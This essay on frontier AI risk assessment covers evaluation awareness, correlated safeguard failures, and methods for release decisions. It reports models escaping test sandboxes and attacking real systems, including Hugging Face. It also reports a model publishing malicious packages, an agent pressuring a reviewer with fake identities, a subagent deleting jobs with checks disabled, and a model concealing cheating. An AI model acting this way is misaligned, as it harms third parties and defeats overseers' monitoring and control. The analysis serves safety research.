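Models were already good at recognising tests when Anthropic wrote its first 2026 assessments. In the institute's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading a model's output had become a less reliable way to tell whether it had recognised a test.

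UK AISI's more recent *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI says its own newer models increasingly detect safety tests too. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses automated agents to look for misbehaviour. Not all of these checks depend on the model mistaking a staged test for real use.

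The 96% figure is easy to over-interpret, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. The figure also covers only tests. If a model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.04% of cases. If it also suspects a test in 90% of ordinary use, the true rate there is 0.1%, two and a half times what the testers saw. If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary use, the true rate is 0.9%, more than 20 times as high as in testing. Besides the 96%, a developer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one.

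Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognition affects what a model does. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results:

| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
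|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema notes, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. A model might flag its suspicion that it is being tested and then act exactly as it would have otherwise. In the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act the same whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. Flagging suspicion 43% of the time without acting differently would be harmless, but much smaller changes in behaviour on dangerous tasks would not be.

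One experiment in the August report shows that the effect can occur. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward above all else, which made it much more aware of tests and graders. The trained model cheated significantly less on impossible programming tasks when the researchers presented them as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test required it not to cheat. The same framing made no significant difference before the training. When the researchers told the trained model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done.

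Anthropic built that model to behave badly, so it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary model would do this. But it is relevant to one argument for Claim 3, that models deliberately trained to be misaligned have been unsubtle and easy to catch. Anthropic had already lost some confidence in that argument after OpenAI's systems hacked the company Hugging Face.

### Whether better behaviour means better models

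Anthropic argues under Claim 3 that test recognition only partly undermines its alignment assessments, because it has stress-tested them. Mowshowitz replies that recognition undermines them "a lot more" if the model is dangerously misaligned. This is the important objection, because it separates the average effect of recognition from its effect when the model is dangerously misaligned. Recognising a test makes no important difference if the model is aligned, so a developer that averages over mostly aligned models will find a small effect and learn little about the one model it is worried about.

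The disagreement became concrete after an incident in the institute's own testing. On 4 August the institute reported that, during a hacking exercise with internet access and its cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 had acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. Both organisations then examined the behaviour and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. A better score is consistent with either explanation, although the two have opposite implications for real use.

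The institute's investigation also suggests that a model that suspects a test does not always behave well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats of the exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

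So a model's stated belief that nothing is real may be an excuse for an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. Good behaviour when a model suspects a test, however, is weaker evidence in its favour than it used to be.

More tests of the same kind won't fix this. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, partly so that they can alter a model's internal activity during alignment tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If altering the activity linked to test recognition leaves behaviour unchanged, the original result becomes more credible. Evidence from ordinary use doesn't depend on a staged test convincing the model, and Mowshowitz thinks properly monitored internal trials are valuable. But Anthropic's evidence that a model can't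 evade the monitors in those trials comes largely from tests.

### The same dependence in earlier assessments

Anthropic had recognised a version of the problem before August. Its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 gave stronger reassurance that the model couldn't evade detection for long than that it couldn't carry out a single harmful act.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report first considered experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, then the results of the alignment assessment. It separately considered how well the model could reason without that reasoning being visible, and whether sandbagging could have distorted the results. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 goes further by including a claim titled "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment", under which it discusses the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and whether the model can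 recognize tests.

That claim plays much of the role that Claim 1 plays in the August report, since the alignment results can be trusted only to the extent that the model can't fake them. Resting it partly on the model's unreliability was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but that reassurance would disappear as models improved, just as the potential harm was growing.

By April, the dependence was plain in the summary of the risk update for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively obscured what they were doing. But it saw no dangerous, coherent goals behind this behavior. It judged the overall risk to be very low, though higher than for previous models.

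In August, Anthropic made the assumption more prominent than before by putting it first, naming it, and saying that other claims would fail without it. This makes the argument easier to attack, which is a point in the report's favour.

### From "very low" to "low"

In June, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk rating in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low". On 24 July, the system card for Opus 5 still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, however, the August report rated the risk from misalignment "low".

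In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behave in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's incident when it published the August report. It maintained in the report that its arguments would probably still support "very low", but it raised the rating out of caution.

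Raising the overall rating was the right kind of adjustment, because an error in Claim 1 would shift most of the terms together. The incidents were evidence of a model's propensities rather than direct evidence about Claim 1, and investigators could read much of the model's reasoning afterwards. But the incidents undermined Anthropic's confidence that it understood its models, and that broader doubt is harder to assign to any single factor.

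Mowshowitz thinks "very low" was never a possible rating for the overall risk, because the risk from engineered misalignment is rated low in Claim 8 and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He would lean towards "medium", but notes that Anthropic doesn't strictly define where one rating ends and the next begins.

That lack of definition matters most for Claim 1, where "unlikely" could cover a wide range of probabilities. In the invented example above, a 1% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities gives an expected share of 0.19% of the potential harm, nearly twice the result of assuming Claim 1 is true. A 20% chance gives 1.9%, about 19 times that result. Two people could both call Claim 1 likely to be true and agree on every other number, yet reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

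## Incidents in which several protections failed at once

Anthropic's August report also describes failures unrelated to what a model could hide. In the longest, one setting disabled both a safeguard and the record that would have shown the safeguard was missing.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's contractors talk to its models and judge the responses on what the company calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic from those platforms until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

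A setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and from logging what they would have blocked. A working log would have shown dangerous requests getting through. Without one, Anthropic saw no warnings, just as it would have if no contractor had ever asked about weapons.

Access control was also weak. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many vendors couldn't have screened out even people seeking help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. Such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of those vendors.

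Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk that known types of chemical and biological weapons posed in February from very low to low.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*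 (2026), a security blog's commentary, explains that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

That conclusion is plausible, but staff looked least closely at the 378 conversations, where someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get access to the models would most likely have appeared. They read about 8% of these. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

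Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely, much as nuclear regulators raise their estimate for a whole group of components when one fails. The platforms did have another problem. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. The two problems had different causes, but both occurred on platforms that Anthropic had left out of its risk assessment.

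A third failure took place inside Anthropic, which was not logging or monitoring one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

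### Hacking tests that reached real systems

When the classifiers are off for a hacking test, testers rely on containment, an environment that keeps the model away from real systems. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed tests in which models had attacked or interfered with systems outside the exercise.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the case in which the models' skill mattered most. In July, models taking a hacking test used previously unknown software flaws to get out of their sandbox and onto the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

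The model therefore defeated the containment with the ability that OpenAI was trying to measure. This made the safeguard and the capability assessment fail together, because the model escaped and looked up the answers, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether it could have found them itself.

OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers for the test, and its chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover it. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. A security tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they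 can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models didn't have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular meant that the test machines were connected to the internet, while the models were told they had no connection. This misunderstanding weakened two protections, since it removed the containment and gave the models a reason to treat real targets as part of a simulation.

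Misconfigurations that left internet access open during tests have affected more than one company. OpenAI (2026) reports that such a misconfiguration let one of its models exploit a real website during tests at Irregular, an outside evaluator. Using an outside evaluator can make a company's tests more independent of its own staff, but two companies that use the same evaluator may both be affected by its mistakes.

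Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later withdrew that explanation as too generous (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

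Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated also misled them. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, so a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches even without deception. Protections that work differently did better. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents.

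UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved. Two protections did work. A human maintainer refused a malicious change that an agent had proposed to a public software project, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic about three days after the behaviour began.

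### The kinds of dependence involved

Most of the incidents involve more than one of the three kinds of dependence.

| Incident | One cause disabled several protections | One failure led to another | A model worked against a protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier gap at Anthropic | A setting stopped both blocking and logging | – | – |
| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | – | An agent launched subagents without permission checks | – |
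| Hugging Face breach | The test ran without production classifiers or reasoning monitors | Agents passed stolen credentials and discoveries to other agents | Models broke out of the sandbox |
| Tests at Irregular | A misunderstanding opened the network and made the instructions false | Mythos 5's biased reasoning misled a monitor in a later trial | – |
| Tests at UK AISI | The test ran with open internet access and no cyber classifiers | An outdated view of capability left access too open | An agent used fake identities to pressure a human reviewer, and failed |

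Separate settings for blocking and logging would prevent another failure like the classifier gap. Another breach like the one at Hugging Face is harder to prevent. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another", and it is adding separate layers of network isolation, which should prevent one faulty service from opening every route out. But a model skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in one layer is more likely to find one in the next, so failures will still be correlated even if the layers share no software.

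Another cause common to all three sets of hacking tests was the decision to measure capability with safeguards off. There are good reasons to do this, but it leaves a model least protected when its developer knows least about what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now also checks that sandboxes are sealed, sets explicit limits in the instructions, and uses a classifier that can stop a test in real time. The classifier looks for attempts to leave the test environment, so testers can still measure how well the model hacks inside it.

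### What the figure of 141,006 counts

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which, it says, Claude "could have obtained internet access". It hasn't said how many had a working connection. In a letter to the company, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, accurately describes the 141,006 runs as ones that Anthropic reviewed. Mowshowitz writes, inaccurately, that the AI had open, unintended internet access 141,006 times.

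The three incidents occurred in six of the runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That would be misleading as a failure rate, because models could attack real systems only in runs with a working connection. If there were, hypothetically, only 600 such runs, models attacked real systems in 1 in 100 of them.

The search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in those runs, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of activities and found no other case of similar severity.

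### Why incidents don't give a rate

The incidents show that a single cause can defeat several protections at a frontier developer. They don't show how often this happens, mainly because nobody has published a count of the times one protection failed and the next one held. Suppose a company knows of 10 times when two protections failed together. If the first protection failed 20 times in total, the second failed in half of those cases, but if the first failed 10,000 times, the second failed in 0.1% of them.

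The nuclear database includes single failures, which makes it possible to estimate how often protections fail together. AI companies mention their single failures only in passing. For example, Anthropic says that models in its internal tests used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising any outside systems, but it doesn't say how many such cases there were. Leaving out such cases makes joint failures look more common than they are.

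Failures that nobody discovers have the opposite effect, and a failure that disables monitoring is especially likely to go undiscovered. Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from an outsider, about the unmonitored subagents from the damage, and about the hacking incidents after another company's disclosure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors sampled only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the hacking incidents occurred.

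Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft of its August report, and the review objected that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment. Casar complains that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how often its internal models acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, or which models and period the 141,006 runs cover. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those companies may have had fewer failures or looked less hard for them.

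Outside investigators can reduce this problem, but so far they have worked within limits the company set. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026). By OpenAI's account, agents first got unintended internet access in May and were still attacking its internal systems on 19 July.

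UK AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs in its test (8%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The only run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved involved a credential that another company's agent had left exposed. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

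By recreating an incident many times, developers can estimate the probability that a model's own restraint fails when the test has already gone wrong. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates could be quite different on real systems.

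## Ways to bring dependence into a release decision

Incidents don't show how often safeguards would fail if the capability assessment were wrong, so a developer will usually have to decide on a release without knowing that rate. It can still work out whether knowing the rate would change its decision. In the running example, a model that passed its capability tests has a 10% chance of being dangerous anyway (A), and the safeguards fail 5% of the time overall (F). Suppose the developer will accept a joint failure probability of at most 1%, which is an invented figure like the others.

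### Where the decision changes

| P(F given A) | P(A and F) | Within the tolerance? | Highest P(A) that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | Only just | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | No | 0.033 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | No | 0.02 |

The decision changes if P(F | A) reaches 0.10, which would mean the safeguards fail only twice as often on a dangerous model as they do overall. A developer that multiplied its two results would get 0.005 and think it had a comfortable margin.

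The table also helps in choosing which test to run. If the developer considers the four rows equally likely, the average joint probability is about 0.024, which is too high. More capability testing might halve P(A), but that would only lower the average to 0.012. More safeguard tests of the usual kind would reveal little about P(F | A), because the model is harmless in nine-tenths of the cases that P(F) averages over. A test that measured P(F | A) directly would show which row applies, and in two of the four the developer could release the model.

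P(F | A) would also matter after release. If the developer then discovered that the model was dangerous, P(A) would become 1 and the remaining risk would equal P(F | A).

### Supposing that the capability assessment is wrong

To measure P(F | A), the developer first writes down what the model could do if the assessment were wrong, and how the tests might have missed it. The developer then needs a stand-in for a model that could do those things. It could put a stronger, unreleased model behind the same safeguards, or instruct the current model to evade its monitors, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Red-teamers attack the stand-in with every safeguard running, and the developer uses their success rate in place of the 5%.

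The test needs few attempts. If 29 independent attempts all fail to get past the safeguards, the developer can be 95% confident that P(F | A) is below 0.10. If the true figure is 0.30, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first ten attempts will succeed.

Finding a good stand-in is much harder. As in the earlier example with three kinds of model, the dangerous models that an assessment misses tend to be the evasive ones, so a developer should prefer stand-ins that are good at hiding what they can do. Even then, a model that evades monitors on instruction may behave differently from one that does so without being told to. Each stand-in is also only one model, so even a thousand trials with it don't show how well the safeguards would work on another.

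If there is no suitable stand-in, the developer can ask experts to estimate P(F | A). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends formal procedures for such estimates, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their answers.

### Limits, defaults and credit

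A developer can also report what its existing results imply without assuming anything about dependence. With P(A) = 0.10 and P(F) = 0.05, the joint probability lies between 0 and 0.05. The tolerance falls inside that range, so the results don't establish whether the joint probability is within it. Reporting only 0.005, which assumes independence, would have hidden this. Reducing either probability to 0.01 would keep the joint probability within the tolerance, whatever the dependence between the failures.

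Reporting upper and lower limits on the probability of joint failure requires no new data, but the range between them is often too wide to act on, and adding similar safeguard layers doesn't reduce the upper limit.

Until it has a measurement, a developer can narrow the range by assuming a default value for beta, the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the other layers. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of attacks. Multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 8,000, but with a default beta of 0.2, the shared cause alone contributes 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 100. As with reactor equipment, adding layers can't reduce that contribution. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered AI guardrails, includes the same limit.

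Yang's experiment is a better guide to the size of the default than the nuclear values. One AI judge missed about half of the dangerous actions that another had missed, so a default of 0.5 would be reasonable for two language models that check the same thing. The default for a rule list and a language model should be well above the 12% that Yang measured, since nobody in the experiment was trying to evade both. Any default must be high enough to make measurement worthwhile, or developers will simply keep it.

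In a stricter method, the developer names the main suspected cause of failure, excludes every safeguard it would defeat, and recalculates with the rest. Suppose the main worry is that the model can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. The developer then assumes that a monitor that reads this reasoning would give no protection if the capability tests were wrong. If the tests have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the other safeguards would fail 20% of the time in that case, the joint probability of both failures is 0.02. The developer has to add a protection that doesn't depend on the written reasoning, or hold the model back.

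The monitor should still get credit for catching ordinary misuse, where the model isn't hiding anything. Otherwise the developer would have little reason to maintain it. A more serious weakness of this method is that the developer may name the wrong cause, and so cross out useful safeguards and keep the ones that will fail.

### Testing the stack and changing what is in it

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a stack whose layers were tested only one at a time "has no measured robustness". Testing every possible stack would take many tests, so Yang recommends two stages. The developer compares candidate layers in pairs to choose which ones to combine, and then tests the combination, because the results for pairs don't predict what will get through the full stack. The tested stack has to match the released one, and the result no longer applies once a component changes. The result also applies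 only to the model as tested, so if the model is more capable than the developer thinks, even a perfect score is weak evidence about how well the stack will work.

If the test shows that two layers fail together, adding a third of the same type will help little. Nuclear regulators have long looked for protections that differ in kind. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide to judging redundancy, diversity and segregation as protection against common-cause failure. Under an NRC review guide, a particular specialist is responsible for deciding whether a proposed backup system is independent enough. AI developers could copy this arrangement, since otherwise neither the team that tests capabilities nor the team that tests safeguards is responsible for judging independence.

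Fixed rules, access limits and human review all work differently from a classifier. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a database works no matter how persuasive the agent's reasons are, but it covers only what its writers thought of. Access limits can keep a dangerous person away from a model whose classifiers would have failed, if somebody vets the users properly. Human reviewers may notice problems that a language model would classify as acceptable, but not if they have too much to read.

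A protection that differs from the existing ones can be worth adding even if it is less reliable. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks. Adding a similar layer that also misses 10% of all attacks, but half of those the first layer misses, gives a joint miss rate of 5%. Adding a layer that misses 30% of attacks, independently of the first, gives 3%. Dung and Mai make the same argument about research, which they think should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail less often but for the usual reasons.

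The last method is to reassess everything after any one failure, much as the NRC does for a plant. The more dependence a developer assumed, the more a safeguard failure should raise its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. In the four rows of the table, that estimate becomes 10%, 20%, 60% or 100%. A developer that had assumed independence would stay at 10% and see no reason to recheck the model.

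Small safeguard failures are too frequent for a developer to repeat the whole assessment after each one, so it needs to decide beforehand which failures will trigger a review. A single jailbreak that works on a harmless topic probably shouldn't trigger one, but a monitor missing a model's attempt to hide something should, because the model's ability to hide things could also have distorted the capability tests.

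### Fixed guarantees for the worst events

All these methods produce a probability or a range. Touzet and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for the most severe harms. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with fixed (deterministic) requirements.

Under a fixed requirement, a system must survive a specified severe event, however unlikely that event is. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Probabilistic assessment covers the much wider range of accidents that no fixed requirement specifies. The nuclear industry came to rely on it more after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which equipment failures and human errors interacted in a way that analysts had struggled to predict using fixed requirements.

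The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, is the strictest of the examples. It doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to produce measurements, test results or observations that others can check. They do use probabilities for hazards that have no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

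An AI developer could combine the two approaches by listing the events it won't accept at any probability, setting a worst-case test for each one, and comparing the estimated risk of everything else with its tolerance. The tests could resemble those in the nuclear industry, where analysts assume that a major coolant pipe breaks and that there is a failure in the most important safety system at the same time. Similarly, the developer could assume that the model has the dangerous capability and that its best safeguard has failed, then require the remaining safeguards to prevent the harm. Because the developer assumes the joint failure, it can account for dependence without estimating P(F | A).

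Touzet and colleagues think AI developers can't yet provide guarantees of this strength about their models. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to list every serious accident it could cause. It may find ways around a rule that looked secure, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. They therefore want much more research into provably safe AI systems.

Developers can set fixed requirements for the ordinary software around a model before that research is done. They could require, and check, that no single setting turns off both blocking and logging and that test machines have no internet connection. Checking the first requirement would have exposed Anthropic's classifier gap much sooner, and meeting the second would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Neither would stop a model that breaks out through an unknown flaw.

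Fixed requirements can also be wasteful. For digital control systems in reactors, US policy required applicants to analyse every postulated common-mode failure for every event in the safety evaluation. NRC staff wrote that the policy had worked, but that it did not allow the use of risk estimates to decide whether a plant needed a different kind of backup. A plant might therefore have to install the same backup for an unlikely danger as for a likely one.

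### When models build, defend and test software

Most of the methods so far assume that people design the tests and judge the results. But in software, one family of models may now write a program, defend it and search it for flaws. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to decide how much to trust this arrangement.

Standards for independent checking require checkers to be separate from developers in their technical work, management and funding. A developer and a checker at different companies could meet all three conditions and still use the same model. Ghanem therefore looks at what the two share, including training data, model ancestry, training methods and tools. They may also share a method of checking, or judge the work against the same faulty specification.

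Ghanem would measure dependence with the ratio of miss rates described earlier, rather than assume independence from the organisation chart. Suppose the builder leaves a flaw in 20% of its programs and the checker misses 10% of flaws from elsewhere. If their failures were independent, 2% of programs would go out with an undetected flaw. With a ratio of 3, the figure is 6%. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes.

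The ratio then affects how much a model may do by itself. Ghanem also considers how much harm a mistake would cause, whether people could undo it, how quickly someone has to act, and whether an attacker could influence the model's inputs. The table gives some of the results for security testing.

| What the model may do | Example |
|---|---|
| Act alone and report afterwards | Search for crashes in an isolated environment |
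| Act alone within preset limits, while a person can stop it | Attack an isolated copy of a system, with outside network access blocked |
| Act once a person has approved the action | Attack a live system |
| Draft a proposal but not decide | Change the specification |

Ghanem doesn't think people should approve everything. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws without human help. Other models and conventional analysis tools can provide much of the independence a checker needs. People still need to decide what the software should do, answer for the result, and stop the process if an attacker may have compromised all the automated checks.

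Human reviewers can lose their independence too. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Ghanem proposes having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and planting faults in the work they review to test whether they are still checking. Both are sensible conditions for counting human review as a separate safeguard.

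Ghanem proposes the framework but reports no new experiment, and nobody has yet tested directly whether builder, defender and breaker fail together when they share a model. Ghanem leaves each organisation to choose an acceptable ratio, so a company under pressure to release could choose a lenient one. Still, the measurement would be useful to an AI company that relies on its own models to write, operate and attack its safeguards.

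### Whether to put numbers on the risk

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise AI companies for not estimating these probabilities. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series in which contributors speak for themselves. They reviewed five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None set out a process for estimating the chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance that the mitigations would fail, or the remaining risk.

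They want companies to publish such estimates and the reasoning behind them, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect honest figures would show the companies taking unacceptable risks, but they say readers who don't expect this can still see the gaps in the frameworks.

There are also reasonable arguments against using numbers. A guess expressed as a number can look like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers, but they warn that people give figures too much weight, and they don't claim that figures are more accurate than words. AI companies also have no long record of failures to check their estimates against, and a company whose estimate must stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce one that is low enough. The frameworks have also changed since Collman and colleagues reviewed them. Anthropic's August 2026 report assesses, in words rather than numbers, how likely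 undetected misalignment is and how much of the harm would go unmitigated.

Collman and colleagues respond to the objection that people would dispute the numbers by saying that this is largely why the numbers should be published. I think they are right, because someone who disagrees with a published P(F | A) of 0.05 can propose a test that would show it to be 0.30, whereas "unlikely" could describe either value. They also argue that a wide range is the correct result when understanding is poor.

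The running example shows that a release decision may not need a precise estimate. An expert who puts P(F | A) at 0.2 and another who puts it at 0.5 disagree by a factor of more than two, but both would refuse to release the model. If one says 0.05 and the other says 0.20, averaging their estimates would give false precision. The developer should report that its evidence isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

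The shortage of failure records is a bigger problem for estimating P(A) than for estimating how layers fail together, because a developer can measure joint failures by attacking the layers. Estimates of P(A) will depend on judgement for some time, which is a reason to check how the decision changes as the estimate varies.

### False refusals and excessive caution

Adding safeguards also means refusing more harmless requests. Making the safeguards more independent can worsen this problem, because fewer of their mistaken refusals overlap. If two classifiers each refuse 5% of harmless requests, together they refuse 5% when they always refuse the same ones and 9.75% when they refuse independently. The developer could block only what both classifiers flag, but then a harmful request would get through if either one missed it.

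A developer can limit the drawbacks of extra safeguards by replacing a redundant layer instead of adding a new one, or by using the strictest safeguards only for topics where severe harm is possible. It should also compare safeguard stacks at the same rate of false refusals, because a stack can catch more attacks by refusing more of everything, without being better designed.

Withholding a useful model also means losing its benefits, for example to medicine or cyberdefence. If a developer exaggerates each input to be safe, assumes the worst possible dependence and then sets a strict tolerance, it may reject almost every model without knowing how cautious it has been. It would do better to use its best estimates and add one explicit allowance for error. Too many precautions can even reduce safety. Ghanem expects people who must approve a great many actions to catch fewer mistakes than people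 who audit a sample, though this is a hypothesis to test.

The risk of being too cautious is a poor reason to assume that failures are independent. Dung and Mai argue that, other things being equal, developers should proceed more carefully if their safety techniques tend to fail together. Assuming a high correlation by default needn't block a release for long, because a developer can replace the assumption with a measurement. It can also release to vetted customers first while it collects the evidence.

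### Written arguments

Some researchers would focus mainly on a safety case, the structured written argument described earlier. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) favour this approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI* because developers can use whatever evidence suits the system but must state their assumptions, so reviewers can find the weak ones. They also think very specific commitments may be inappropriate for future systems that people understand poorly.

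This helps reviewers notice dependence. A reviewer who reads "the safeguards will hold because the model can't evade them, and we know this from our capability tests" can see that two reassurances depend on the same evidence, which they couldn't see from a residual risk of 0.5%.

Touzet and colleagues object that the writer of a safety case looks for enough evidence to argue that a system is safe, which is not the same as tracing all the ways it could cause harm. A convincing argument may leave plausible failures unexamined. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks people writing safety cases would get better results if they tried to show that the system was *unsafe*. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

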